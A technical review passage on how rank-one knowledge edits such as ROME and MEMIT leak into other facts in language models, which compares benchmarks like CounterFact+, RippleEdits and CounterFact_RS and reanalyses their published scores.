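The neighbourhood test does detect one serious failure, where an edit responds to the question instead of the name. An edited model that answered "Rome" whenever a prompt asked where something was would fail almost every neighbourhood prompt. Liu and colleagues produced something close to this failure in *Relation Also Knows* by making rank-one edits at the last token of the relation, with nothing to tie the edit to its subject. The Neighbourhood Score fell from 78.6% to 35.1% in GPT-2 XL and from 83.7% to 23.7% in GPT-J.

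Several older methods fail in a similar way. When KE and MEND, which train a second network to make the edits, were used to change Pierre Curie's field to medicine, they also changed the model's answer for the physicist Robert Millikan to medicine. ROME left the model's original answer for Millikan, which was incorrectly astronomy, unchanged.

ROME's good score on this test is therefore evidence that its edits barely affect other subjects when the prompt doesn't mention the edited one, as the small edit responses of other names would predict. Yao and colleagues found support for this with a stricter measure, which counts how often the model's prediction on CounterFact's unrelated prompts stays the same after an edit. With ROME, it stayed the same 93.6% of the time in GPT-J and 94.5% in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX.

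A neighbour can receive part of the stored change and still keep its old answer, so the Neighbourhood Score doesn't measure the edit response itself. It also doesn't predict how the model will behave when a prompt names the edited subject. In Wang and colleagues' tests on GPT-J, MEMIT left the Neighbourhood Score at 82.5%, compared with 82.4% for the unedited model, but the same edits more than halved the scores on both of their tests that include the subject's name.

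## Leakage when the edited subject is only mentioned

The Louvre example comes from a 48-hour hackathon on interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, which Alignment Jam (2022) ran from 11 to 13 November 2022. In *Model editing hazards at the example of ROME*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and Hölscher (2022) used ROME to edit a model so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. When given the text "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from", the edited model continued with "Rome". The first sentence mentions the Louvre but not its location, and the second is unrelated to museums.

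The edited model did not put the Louvre in Italy, although that follows from the edit. Yet the edit changed answers where the new fact implied nothing, so the leak doesn't seem to come from the model drawing too many conclusions from that fact. Fine-tuning at first seemed to get such consequences right, but it also leaked, though less often.

They wrote that any mention of the Louvre would trigger "Rome". A few hand-written prompts can't establish a claim that broad, and they proposed a harder specificity test to check it. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher and one of the judges, called the project a clever minimal example of a hole in ROME's metrics, but added that those metrics were still better than the ones other papers used.

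### CounterFact+

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues built a harder test, CounterFact+, in 2023 by putting the edited sentence in front of each neighbourhood prompt in CounterFact. In the record about Danielle Darrieux, for example, "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English." comes directly before "The native language of Montesquieu is". The correct next word is still "French". The record's other nine neighbourhood prompts get the same opening sentence, and the Neighbourhood Score works as before. The researchers call the benchmark dynamic because the opening sentence depends on the edit under test.

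The opening sentence starts with the exact text of the edited prompt, so the key at "Darrieux" is usually very close to the subject key, and the matrix adds nearly the full stored change there. The question also follows immediately. Both features make CounterFact+ close to a worst case for mention leakage. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues did not test dialogues or longer conversations, where the name might be much further from the question.

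They edited three models one fact at a time, using MEMIT among other methods. The table gives the models' Neighbourhood Scores in per cent. The last column is the edited model's drop minus the unedited model's drop, which estimates how much of the damage the edit causes.

| Model | Method | CounterFact | CounterFact+ | Drop | Drop beyond the unedited model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | none | 75 | 46 | 29 | |
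| | ROME | 72 | 11 | 61 | 32 |
| | FT-L | 52 | 21 | 31 | 2 |
| GPT-2 XL | none | 78 | 52 | 26 | |
| | ROME | 76 | 14 | 62 | 36 |
| | MEMIT | 77 | 32 | 45 | 19 |
| | FT-L | 71 | 38 | 33 | 7 |
| GPT-J | none | 83 | 63 | 20 | |
| | ROME | 79 | 33 | 46 | 26 |
| | MEMIT | 82 | 40 | 42 | 22 |
| | FT-L | 79 | 54 | 25 | 5 |

A ROME edit lowers GPT-J's accuracy by 4 points on the ordinary prompts, but by 30 points, from 63 to 33, when the prompt begins by mentioning the edited subject. The edit must therefore have turned at least 30 of every 100 answers from right to wrong, nearly half of those the unedited model got right. In GPT-2 XL, the share is nearly three quarters.

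The ranking of the methods changes as well. Constrained fine-tuning (FT-L) has the lowest score on CounterFact in both GPT-2 models and ties with ROME for the lowest in GPT-J, but it has the highest score on CounterFact+ in all three. This is probably partly because its edits are weaker. In GPT-2 XL, they carry over to only about half as many paraphrases as ROME's. An edit that often fails when someone rewords the question about Darrieux is also less likely to affect a question about Montesquieu. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues raise the same concern about FT-L and don't recommend it as a solution.

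Edited models often gave the new object a much higher probability than the right answer. In GPT-2 XL with a ROME edit, the new object was more probable by 38 percentage points on average. In the unedited model, the right answer was more probable by 8 points on the same prompts.

In unedited models, the opening sentence widens the right answer's average lead from 5 to 8 points in GPT-2 XL and from 7 to 11 in GPT-J, although both models then pass fewer prompts. This is probably because a sentence about somebody's mother tongue makes it clear that the name of a language should come next, which raises the probability of both right and wrong languages. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found in the same kind of test that unedited GPT-J gave the right answer an average probability of 6.2% without the opening sentence and 13.8% with it.

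In one test, the right answer still had a probability of 10.5% after a ROME edit, while the new object had 24.9%. Judging by the 11-point lead that Hoelscher-Obermaier's team measured on similar prompts, the new object probably had about 3% before the edit. If so, most of its gain came from other words rather than the right answer. The model still seems to retrieve the right answer, such as French for Montesquieu, but ranks the leaked answer higher.

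### Copying from the opening sentence

CounterFact+ does not isolate the effect of the subject's name, because the opening sentence also contains the new object. Language models tend to repeat words that have just appeared. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues suggest that this recency bias explains why the unedited models do worse on CounterFact+, since nothing in their weights favours English for Darrieux.

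That sentence gives an edited model more ways to go wrong. The vector at "Darrieux" carries the stored change, the model predicts "English" with high confidence at the following "is", and the word "English" itself comes next. Attention at the end of the prompt could pick up the wrong answer from any of these places, and the Neighbourhood Score doesn't show which one.

Subtracting the unedited model's drop, as the table does, removes the effect of copying only if the edited and unedited models copy equally often. The result may be too low, because a prompt that already fails through copying can't fail again through the edit. Unedited GPT-2 XL fails 48% of the prompts, either by copying or because it lacks the fact. The result may also be too high as a measure of the name's own effect, because the edit might make the model more likely to copy from the sentence. That extra copying would still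 be damage from the edit, but the CounterFact+ scores would then overstate the harm done by a bare mention of Darrieux.

The Neighbourhood KL Divergence is a second check. It compares the edited and unedited models on the same prompt, so both can copy the word "English" from it. The table shows how many times larger the divergence is with the opening sentence than without it.

| Method | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
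|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 16 | 22 | 5 |
| MEMIT | not tested | 31 | 11 |
| FT-L | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

If the opening sentence only caused the same copying in the edited and unedited models, it wouldn't make their outputs diverge like this. MEMIT's factors are large partly because it changes the model so little on ordinary prompts. With the opening sentence, MEMIT's divergence is about the same as FT-L's in GPT-2 XL and about twice as large in GPT-J. ROME's is about three and a half times FT-L's in both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The evidence that FT-L leaks less than ROME is therefore stronger than the evidence that it leaks less than MEMIT.

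Only the ratios between these values are safe to use, because the published divergences, all between about 0.0000003 and 0.00003, are too small for the formula that Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues give. In GPT-2 XL with the opening sentence, ROME moved the right answer's average lead from 8 points to −38, a shift of about 0.46 in probability. By Pinsker's inequality, the KL divergence between two distributions is at least d²/2, where d is the total difference between their probabilities, added up over all words. Here d is at least 0.46, so the divergence should be at least 0.1. The published figure is 0.000033, about 3,000 times smaller.

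The most likely explanation is that the calculation averaged over the vocabulary instead of summing, as the formula does. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, and multiplying 0.000033 by that number gives about 1.7, which is plausible for such a large change. Averaging divides every value for a model by the same number, so it doesn't change the ratios between them.

Neither check separates the effect of the subject's name from the effect of the new object, which would take a prompt that contains only one of them. "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" contains the name but not "Rome", and the edited model still answered "Rome", so it can't have copied the answer from the prompt. Wang and colleagues provide indirect evidence that the name matters: wrong answers become more probable as attention to the edited subject's name changes more. But a single prompt can't show how often the name alone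 causes leakage, and neither can CounterFact+, because its prompts always include the new object.

CounterFact already has the data for a cleaner experiment. Each record lists other subjects for whom the new object is true, and the Danielle Darrieux record includes George Orwell and Meryl Streep as speakers of English. Opening a prompt with "George Orwell spoke English" would show how often the edited model copies the language when the edited subject is absent. Opening it with "Danielle Darrieux was an actress" would show the effect of her name when the language isn't mentioned. Running both prompts on the edited and unedited models would show how much of the 26 points GPT-J loses under ROME comes from copying and how much from leakage through the name.

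### Newer and larger models

Wang and colleagues repeated the CounterFact+ test in 2025 under the name Distract Neighbourhood Score, on five models from 1.1 to 20 billion parameters. They edited 1,683 facts one at a time, half from CounterFact and half from a set about popular Wikipedia subjects. They used GPT-4 to remove test questions about subjects directly connected to the edited one, so that a changed answer would more clearly be a mistake.

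The table gives their scores in per cent. The last two columns again subtract the unedited model's drop from the edited model's.

| Model | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT | Extra drop, ROME | Extra drop, MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1B | 56.0 | 47.1 | 32.6 | 8 | 21 |
| GPT-J, 6B | 62.0 | 30.4 | 38.0 | 29 | 23 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 64.3 | 52.2 | 30.6 | 7 | 29 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 62.6 | 55.7 | 35.8 | 6 | 23 |
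| GPT-NeoX, 20B | 58.3 | 8.8 | 16.2 | 42 | 39 |

The GPT-J results agree well with the earlier ones. Wang's team ran ROME on all 21,919 CounterFact records and got a score of 29.4%, compared with 62.7% for the unedited model. Hoelscher-Obermaier's team had found 33% and 63%, respectively.

Wang and colleagues print two sets of scores for MEMIT on GPT-J. The table above uses the set from their main results, a Neighbourhood Score of 81.4% and a Distract Neighbourhood Score of 38.0%. Another of their tables gives 82.5% and 30.6%, but that row is probably Llama 3's, printed in the wrong place. Those two scores and most other numbers in the row are identical to the ones for Llama 3. The row also gives the right answer an average probability of 10.4% on ordinary neighbourhood prompts, which is close to unedited Llama 3 (11.2%) and far from unedited GPT-J (6.2%).

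Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues found preliminary signs that larger models leak less. After ROME edits, the CounterFact+ score rose from 11% in GPT-2 medium to 14% in GPT-2 XL and 33% in GPT-J. They cautioned that the unedited models also improved with size, and didn't claim that the problem would disappear in very large models. Subtracting the unedited models' drops leaves 32, 36 and 26 points, which is not much of a trend. The newer results don't support the idea. GPT-NeoX, the largest of the five models, leaks the most with either method, and with ROME, TinyLlama, the smallest, leaks about as little as Llama 3 and Llama 2.

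A model's family seems to matter more than its size. ROME lowers the scores of the three Llama-type models by an extra 6 to 8 points, compared with an extra 29 for GPT-J and 42 for GPT-NeoX. Five models are too few to tell which feature of the two families is responsible. The edits also differed, since Wang's team edited layer 15 in Llama 2 and layer 5 in GPT-NeoX, for example.

Some of GPT-NeoX's low score may come from a poor choice of layer for the edit. ROME lowered the model's ordinary Neighbourhood Score from 80.6% to 72.7% and its fluency from 619 to 580, which suggests damage beyond the edited subject. But MEMIT, applied at layers 13 to 16, left fluency at 615 and still lowered the Distract Neighbourhood Score to 16.2%. A different layer may still help, but the only alternative on record didn't help much.

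MEMIT, which spreads an edit over several layers, leaks somewhat less than ROME in the GPT-type models but three to four times as much in the Llama-type models. In Llama 3, at least, weaker ROME edits don't explain the difference, because both methods made the new object more probable on 99.5% of paraphrases. A finding that one method leaks less than the other therefore applies only to the models tested.

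Editing methods unrelated to rank-one edits can also leak in this way. Wang and colleagues also tested WISE, which stores edits in a separate side memory and uses a gate to control when the model draws on it. In GPT-J, WISE scored 67.1% on ordinary neighbourhood prompts and 5.9% when the edited sentence came before them, an extra drop of 41 points. Perhaps the edited sentence opens the gate, and the side memory then also affects the answer about the other subject.

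### Questions on other topics

In CounterFact+ and in Wang's version, the question is always about the same relation as the edit. For example, a sentence about one person's mother tongue comes before a question about another person's. The question about Obama's origins was less closely related to the edit, and there is much less evidence on how often edits leak into questions like that.

Wang and colleagues also put the edited sentence in front of questions from PIQA, a multiple-choice test about everyday physical tasks, and concluded that the edit harms even entirely unrelated tasks. Their results support this for GPT-NeoX, where adding the sentence lowered the unedited model's accuracy from 78.1% to 76.5% and the ROME-edited model's from 77.2% to 72.8%. In the other four models, the sentence lowered accuracy by about as much with the edit as without it. GPT-J's accuracy, for example, fell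 from 74.7% to 74.1% without an edit and from 74.7% to 74.4% with one.

PIQA is a weak test for this purpose, however. The model only has to choose between two given answers about, say, a household task, and neither is likely to contain "Rome" or "English". A model that inserted the new object wherever it could might still choose correctly. The result rules out broad confusion after a mention in most of these models, but it doesn't show whether the new object would appear in an open answer.

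Question format may matter too. Wang's team also tested GPT-J on 2,532 records that combined question-and-answer items from zsRE with recent facts from Wikipedia. When the edited sentence came first, the ROME-edited model scored 31.8% and the unedited model 35.4%. Without that sentence, the unedited model scored 73.5%. The gap between the two models is small mainly because the sentence alone causes most of the drop, leaving little accuracy for the edit to reduce.

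### Whole articles by edited models

All these scores depend on the word that comes directly after the prompt. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024) introduces LEME, a test in which edited models write whole passages. It uses two prompts for each edit. If the edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, one prompt asks for an article about the tower that covers its city, country, location and architect. The other asks for an article about the Champ de Mars, the park in Paris where the tower stands, that covers its city, country, nearby landmarks and restaurants. The model writes the two articles separately.

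The second subject was chosen by searching Wikidata for entities connected to both the edited subject and the old object, then taking the one with the most such connections. In this example the tower is one of the park's nearby landmarks, so a good article about the park should mention it. The prompt never names the tower, but the edit can still leak. Once the model writes "Eiffel Tower" itself, the edited matrix adds the stored change at that name, and everything the model writes afterwards can draw on it.

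Rosati and colleagues rated 600 such passages for each method on a scale from 1 to 7. The factual consistency rating measures how well a passage agrees with what was true before the edit.

| Model | Method | Article on the edited subject | Article on the related subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | none | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| | ROME | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| | MEMIT | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| | fine-tuning | 2.1 | 3.7 |
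| GPT-J | none | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| | ROME | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| | MEMIT | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| | fine-tuning | 2.1 | 4.1 |

They call the loss "factual drift" and conclude that ROME and MEMIT suffer from it much more than other methods. That is true in comparison with MEND, which left Llama-2-7b-chat at 3.4 on the edited subject, but constrained fine-tuning drifted almost as much as ROME. MEND's edits were also less effective in that model, with a rating of 3.1 for agreement with the new fact, compared with 5.4 for ROME and 5.1 for constrained fine-tuning. A method can apparently show little drift in this test by not changing very much. In GPT-J, however, MEND had the best rating for the new fact and no loss of factual consistency. Across all the passages, the two ratings had no significant correlation.

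Articles on the edited subject also lose marks for some changes that the edit should cause, such as a new country for the Eiffel Tower. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that some drift may be desirable, but a small comparison with human writing suggests that most of the drift isn't necessary. For 12 edits, the researchers wrote articles as if the new fact were true. Volunteers rated these articles higher for factual consistency than those by the ROME-edited Llama model. The unedited model's articles also scored higher than the edited model's on nearly every quality except agreement with the new fact and staying on topic.

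The articles on related subjects are more relevant to mention leakage, and they show a smaller drop of 0.8 points for ROME in Llama-2-7b-chat and 0.6 in GPT-J. For example, after an edit changed the French actress Jeanne Moreau's birthplace to Poland, the model wrote an article about her teacher, Denis d'Inès, that made him Polish too, although a pupil's birthplace doesn't imply her teacher's nationality. The ratings don't record whether each article mentioned the edited subject before the error, so they can't show how much of the drop comes from a mention.

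The ratings are also not very precise. They come from a classifier trained on GPT-4's ratings. When eight volunteers rated passages by hand, their agreement was 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was higher, at 0.65, in a separate exercise where four of the researchers marked whether each passage supported or contradicted particular facts. They again found that passages supported fewer true facts after ROME edits than without an edit.

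Short tests would not have predicted which edits drift. The correlations between factual consistency and the usual next-word scores, including Yao and colleagues' measure of locality, were all between −0.08 and 0.05. Rosati and colleagues suspect that these scores mostly measure which words tend to occur together.

To see what goes wrong, they read 200 of the lowest-rated samples, which are not typical. After MEMIT changed the birthplace of the French writer Paul Guimard to Russia, the model described a Russian cosplayer born in the 1980s. An edit that moved the band Barren Earth to Sydney also changed its subgenre and members. In the human survey, a ROME-edited model described the composer Benedetto Marcello as a jazz musician whose parents were Antonino and Teresa Jazz. Wang and colleagues report a similar case in GPT-J. After a ROME edit changed the baseball player DeWayne Wise's position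 from outfielder to forward, the model also gave him a childhood in Poland and parents called Zbigniew and Barbara.

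## Leakage into other facts about the edited subject

After an edit that moves the Louvre to Rome, a change in the museum's country follows from the edit, but a change in its architect is a leak. A test of same-subject leakage has to distinguish the two, or it will count correct inferences as damage.

### Sorting consequences from leaks

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* gives the most explicit method. Cohen and colleagues define the ripple effect of an edit as all the facts that a model must add, change or delete to match the world after the edit. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, covers 54 Wikidata relations. It uses hand-made lists of dependent relations, with logical rules for working out the new answers. One rule makes location transitive, so if the Louvre is in Rome and Rome is in Italy, then the Louvre is in Italy.

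The relation specificity test checks whether answers to questions about relations outside the lists stay the same, as they should. Each edit has about four to eight of these questions.

Some edits have far more consequences than others. Moving Rome from Italy to France would change which country the Colosseum is in and the language people speak in Rome, while giving the musician Prince another sibling would change much less.

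Cohen and colleagues checked 200 of their test questions by hand and found that the subject, relation and answer fit together in all of them, which rules out questions like "The capital of Hilary Clinton is". They did not report checking whether each fact should remain true after the edit, which is harder to judge.

### Disputable cases

The running example in RippleEdits shows how hard that judgement can be. The edit gives Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. In the illustration of relation specificity, Prince's mother should stay the same. But one of the benchmark's logical rules gives a person the same mother as their sibling, which would make Carminowe's mother Prince's mother too. The new fact alone doesn't determine whether Prince's mother changes, Carminowe's mother changes, or the two are half-brothers.

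Wang and colleagues discuss an edit that makes the German chemist Carl Bosch a Canadian citizen. They think a model might reasonably move his birthplace to Canada too, so they would leave questions about his birthplace out of a specificity test. They would keep questions about his gender, which should stay the same. But many Canadians were born elsewhere, so the new citizenship makes a Canadian birthplace more likely without implying it.

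In the third case, from *Relation Also Knows*, Liu and colleagues used ROME to edit GPT-2 XL so that it gave Chinese as Lionel Messi's native language. The edit also changed the model's answer for his club from FC Barcelona to Shanghai Shenhua. Nothing in the edit contradicted the original answer, though someone who knew only that a footballer grew up speaking Chinese might well guess a Chinese club.

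A conservative rule of keeping every old fact that the new one doesn't contradict would settle all three cases. Prince would keep his mother, Bosch his birthplace and Messi his club. None of the benchmarks applies exactly this rule. Wang's team again used GPT-4 as a filter, this time to remove questions about properties related to the edit. That should remove most borderline cases, which makes the remaining errors easier to call leaks, but which properties count as related then depends on GPT-4's output.

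### Lost facts and missing consequences

Cohen and colleagues tested ROME on three sets of edits. "Recent" has 2,000 facts added to or changed in Wikidata since July 2022. "Random" and "Popular" have 1,000 false facts each, and the subjects in Popular come from the most viewed pages on Wikipedia. They scored only edits that had worked and questions the model had answered correctly before the edit. An unedited model would therefore score 100% on relation specificity. The edited model passed if the right answer appeared anywhere in the text it generated, which could be up to 20 tokens long.

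The table shows ROME's results in per cent. "New" is the share of consequences that the edited model got right, and "kept" is its relation specificity.

| Model | Recent, new | Recent, kept | Random, new | Random, kept | Popular, new | Popular, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5B | 20.2 | 55.4 | 53.6 | 38.9 | 5.7 | 18.5 |
| GPT-J, 6B | 15.2 | 60.0 | 53.8 | 39.4 | 5.5 | 22.3 |
| LLaMA, 7B | 16.7 | 59.3 | 54.3 | 38.9 | 22.0 | 20.6 |
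| GPT-NeoX, 20B | 27.2 | 80.3 | 61.6 | 50.7 | 36.4 | 50.8 |

The same edit can evidently miss a consequence and also lose a fact that should have stayed the same. After edits to popular subjects, GPT-J on average got 5.5% of the consequences right and kept 22.3% of the facts that should have stayed the same. If both averages cover the same edits, at most 5.5% of the edits produced every consequence and at most 22.3% kept every other fact, so at least 72% failed in both ways.

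The consequences are probably missing partly because the edit depends on the subject's name, and some of these questions are about the old or new object instead. For example, if Prince has a new brother, the brother also has a new sibling, but a question that starts with the brother's name doesn't contain the key that triggers the edit.

A comparison in RippleEdits suggests that a model can draw more correct conclusions from a new fact without more leakage. Instead of editing the weights, Cohen and colleagues put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". On Popular, LLaMA then got 57.2% of the consequences right and kept 78.0% of the other facts, both much higher than with ROME. GPT-NeoX got about as many consequences right as with ROME (37.5%), but kept 74.4% of the other facts instead of 50.8%.

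When an edited model loses a fact in RippleEdits, the new object has not necessarily replaced it. The researchers read 200 of the ROME-edited LLaMA's failures from all parts of the benchmark. In 45% the model avoided answering, with text such as "unknown" or "a mystery", and in 34.5% it gave a wrong answer or unrelated text. In the remaining 20.5% it gave the old answer when it should have given a new one. Relation specificity in this benchmark therefore measures all damage to the subject's other facts, not only answers like "Rome".

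Another test in RippleEdits covers relations with several correct answers. After an edit gives Prince a new sibling, the model should still be able to name Tyka Nelson, his real sister. ROME-edited models answered at least 97% of these questions correctly on Recent and Popular, but only 10% to 31% on Random. Cohen and colleagues suggest that models retain facts about popular subjects more easily. That doesn't explain the high scores on Recent, whose subjects are far less popular than those in Popular. The test also had only about one question for every two edits.

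### A rerun in 2026

*The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) tests several editing methods on 120 edits from the Popular set. The table gives the share of edits that worked and the relation specificity, both in per cent. The last row shows another method, which puts the new fact in the prompt.

| Method | GPT-2 XL, edit works | GPT-2 XL, kept | Llama 2 7B, edit works | Llama 2 7B, kept |
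|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96 | 27 | 99 | 53 |
| MEMIT | 55 | 38 | 98 | 41 |
| Fine-tuning | 30 | 52 | 48 | 53 |
| New fact in the prompt | 96 | 39 | 93 | 86 |

ROME keeps more facts here than in the original test, where it scored 18.5% on GPT-2 XL and 20.6% on the first LLaMA, but the runs aren't closely comparable. Cao and colleagues chose their 120 edits so that enough of them had questions combining two facts, and they give no scores for the unedited models. With so few edits, each of their figures has a margin of error of up to about 9 points, so the difference between ROME and MEMIT on Llama 2 could be partly chance.

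The rerun confirms that a successful edit often damages the subject's other facts without producing the new fact's consequences. Models edited with ROME correctly answered about 20% of the questions that combined the new fact with a fact about the new object, such as the profession of Prince's siblings. When the question described the edited subject instead of naming it, as in "the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records", accuracy was 0% for GPT-2 XL and 4% for Llama 2. This is the expected result if the edit responds to the subject's name.

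Cao and colleagues also tested SAKE, an earlier method, and their own method, MEGA, both of which leave the weights alone and adjust the model's internal vectors while it runs. SAKE kept 38% of the subject's other facts in GPT-2 XL and 48% in Llama 2, and MEGA kept 32% and 33%. Rank-one edits are therefore not the only edits that damage the subject's other facts.

### The Relation Score

RippleEdits counts every lost answer. The Relation Score, which Wang and colleagues introduced, looks specifically for the new object. It is the share of questions about other properties of the edited subject on which

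P\*(right answer) > P\*(new object)

After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, the model passes the prompt "The color of Eiffel Tower is" if it gives the real colour a higher probability than "New York". CounterFact's Neighbourhood Score uses the same rule, but here the prompt keeps the subject and changes the relation.

This rule usefully avoids counting most consequences of an edit as leaks, even without a list of dependent relations. If the edit moves the Louvre to Rome and the model changes its country from France to Italy, the model still passes as long as "France" is more probable than "Rome". A consequence can look like a leak only when the new object is a sensible answer, as "Canada" would be for Bosch's birthplace. The rule also misses many real leaks, including Messi's move to Shanghai Shenhua, because the new object in that edit is "Chinese" rather than the club's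 name.

Wang's team used the 1,683 edits from their test of mention leakage. Their published margins of error are consistent with a sample of about 1,400 questions. The table gives the Relation Scores in per cent, along with the average probability of the right answer before the edit.

| Model | Right answer's probability, unedited | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1B | 15.9 | 85.7 | 19.3 | 22.2 |
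| GPT-J, 6B | 8.8 | 79.7 | 11.9 | 25.8 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 27.0 | 92.7 | 29.4 | 17.4 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 28.7 | 94.9 | 34.9 | 15.9 |
| GPT-NeoX, 20B | 14.5 | 83.8 | 15.1 | 35.2 |

(The MEMIT figure for GPT-J again comes from the main results, not from the row that repeats Llama 3's scores.)

A single ROME edit makes GPT-J fail at least 85% of the questions it passed before. In Llama 2, which does best, the share is at least 63%. Except in TinyLlama, the edits themselves nearly always worked, with both methods making the new object more probable than the old one on at least 99.6% of the edited prompts.

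In the Llama-type models, leakage into other facts about the edited subject is much larger than mention leakage. The ROME-edited Llama 3 scored only 12 points lower than the unedited model when the edited sentence came before a question about somebody else, but 63 points lower when the question was about the edited subject. The gap is about as wide in TinyLlama and Llama 2. Some difference was to be expected, since answering a question about the Louvre requires the vector at "Louvre", while a question about Obama can be answered largely without it. An editor can therefore look fairly safe on tests of mention leakage and still damage most of the model's knowledge about the subject.

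Same-subject leakage also seems to harm the right answer more than mention leakage does. On these questions, ROME raised the new object's average probability in GPT-J to 48.4%, and the right answer fell from 8.8% to 3.3%. If the new object had taken probability from all other words in proportion to their original probabilities, the right answer would have fallen only to about 4.6%. The additional loss suggests that the edit also weakens the stored fact. For mention leakage, the same calculation gives about 10.7% if the new object started near 3%, close to the measured 10.5%. Averages can only hint at what happens on each question, but a ROME edit replaces the MLP output at the subject's name, and that output may have carried some of the subject's other properties. Wang and colleagues also suspect that edits can erase or obscure other knowledge about the subject.

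The leak also occurs with edits other than false facts in fill-in-the-blank form. On the 2,532 records from zsRE and recent Wikipedia facts, ROME lowered GPT-J's Relation Score from 68.2% to 18.8%. Methods that don't use rank-one edits leak too. On GPT-J, the side-memory method WISE scored 25.2% and MEND scored 24.5%.

### CounterFact_RS

CounterFact has no prompts about the edited subject's other properties, so Liu and colleagues added some. They sorted CounterFact's subjects into people, places, organisations and products. For each group they wrote several prompts by hand, using only relations that never occur in CounterFact, such as "plays for the club called". They called the extended benchmark CounterFact_RS and its new score R-Specificity.

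The scoring rule is almost the same as Wang's, but the "right answer" is the unedited model's most probable next word. The unedited model therefore scores 100% by construction, and the benchmark measures changes in the model's answers rather than their accuracy. If GPT-2 XL gave the wrong club for a footballer, an edit that corrected the error could count as a leak. A more serious worry is that the most probable next word can be uninformative, such as "the". The edited model would then pass as long as "the" stayed more probable than the new object, so passing would reveal little about the model's factual knowledge.

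The 2026 version of *Causal Path Alignment* has the most recent scores for unmodified editors. Liu and colleagues made 2,000 edits, one at a time, and repeated the evaluation five times. The R-Specificity scores, in per cent, were:

| Model | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5B | 45.7 | 61.5 | 41.2 |
| GPT-J, 6B | 52.8 | 66.8 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 70.7 | 64.7 | 65.0 |
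| Qwen2.5, 14B | 56.9 | 66.7 | not tested |

AlphaEdit, a 2024 method designed for long series of edits, restricts the weight change so that the matrix's outputs for other stored keys stay the same. This protects facts about other subjects, but it can't protect the model's other facts about the Louvre, because they use the same key as the edit. This may be why AlphaEdit leaks about as much as the older methods. On GPT-2 XL it does slightly worse than ROME.

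Larger models don't reliably leak less here either. ROME leaks more in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model than in the 7-billion one. After ROME edits, the larger model also scored much lower on questions about other subjects, at 61.3% compared with 82.2%. The 14-billion model scored 79.8% on those questions after MEMIT edits, so the ROME edits had probably done broader damage to it, perhaps because of the layers chosen for them.

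In the original test in *Relation Also Knows*, ROME scored about four points lower, with 41.1% on GPT-2 XL, 48.5% on GPT-J and 53.6% on Llama 2 7B. This gap is larger than the variation between repeated runs in the newer study, which was at most 0.4 points for ROME's R-Specificity scores. The choice of edits or details of the set-up may explain it.

Constrained fine-tuning scored much higher in the original test, with 74.9% on GPT-2 XL and 89.1% on GPT-J. As with mention leakage, this is at least partly because its edits were weak. Fewer than half of them carried over to paraphrases. In Llama 2 it scored 99.7%, but only 24.2% of its edits worked.

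### Why GPT-J gets 12% on one test and 53% on the other

After ROME edits, GPT-J scores 11.9% on the Relation Score and 52.8% on CounterFact_RS. Both tests check whether the new object becomes more probable than the answer the model should have kept. The scores differ mostly because the tests compare the new object with different answers.

One difference is that unedited GPT-J fails about 20% of Wang's questions but, by definition, none of Liu's. Dividing each score by the unedited model's score narrows the gap only slightly, to 15% versus 53%.

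The strength of the competing answer probably matters more. In CounterFact_RS the old answer was the model's first choice on every question. In Wang's test the competing answer is a fact the model may hardly know, with an average probability of 8.8% in GPT-J. Suppose an edit raises the new object from almost nothing to a probability of 0.4 on two questions, and every other word shrinks in proportion. An old answer that started at 0.7 falls to 0.42 and still beats the new object, but one that started at 0.09 falls to about 0.05 and loses, so the model passes one question and fails the other with the same leak.

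The results for ROME fit this explanation. The five models in Wang's table rank in the same order by the right answer's probability before the edit as by Relation Score after it, from GPT-J at the bottom to Llama 2 at the top. But with MEMIT the Relation Score order almost reverses, so the model's confidence in the old answer can't be the only factor.

Liu's and Wang's questions also differ. Liu's prompts avoid every relation in CounterFact, so the new object is often the wrong kind of word for them. For example, "Chinese" is an odd name for a football club, and even a strongly edited model may be unlikely to output it there. Wang's questions include some about properties such as birthplace and gender. If the new object is a country or city, it fits a question about birthplace but not one about gender.

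The choice of subjects may also contribute. Half of Wang's edits are about popular Wikipedia subjects. In RippleEdits, ROME-edited GPT-J kept 22.3% of the other facts about popular subjects and 39.4% of those about random ones. The questions also differed between the two groups, so this comparison is only suggestive.

An editor's implementation can matter as much as the test. MEND scored 99.2% on GPT-J in *Relation Also Knows* and 24.5% in Wang's test. MEND makes its edits with a second network that has to be trained first, and the two groups seem to have trained very different versions. On questions about other subjects, Liu and colleagues' version scored 53.8% and Wang and colleagues' version scored 11.8%.

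So neither score, 11.9% or 52.8%, gives the true extent of ROME's leakage in GPT-J. The Relation Score better reflects what happens to facts the model knows only weakly, and CounterFact_RS better reflects what happens to its most confident predictions. Even by the milder measure, one edit makes nearly half of the old answers less probable than the new object. Both tests also leave out wrong answers other than the new object, so the total damage is probably greater than either score suggests.

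### Several edits to one subject

When a footballer moves abroad, the model may need separate edits for the player's new club, league and place of residence. These edits all use the same subject key, so each new edit can leak into the facts that earlier edits inserted, just as it leaks into facts the model learned in training.

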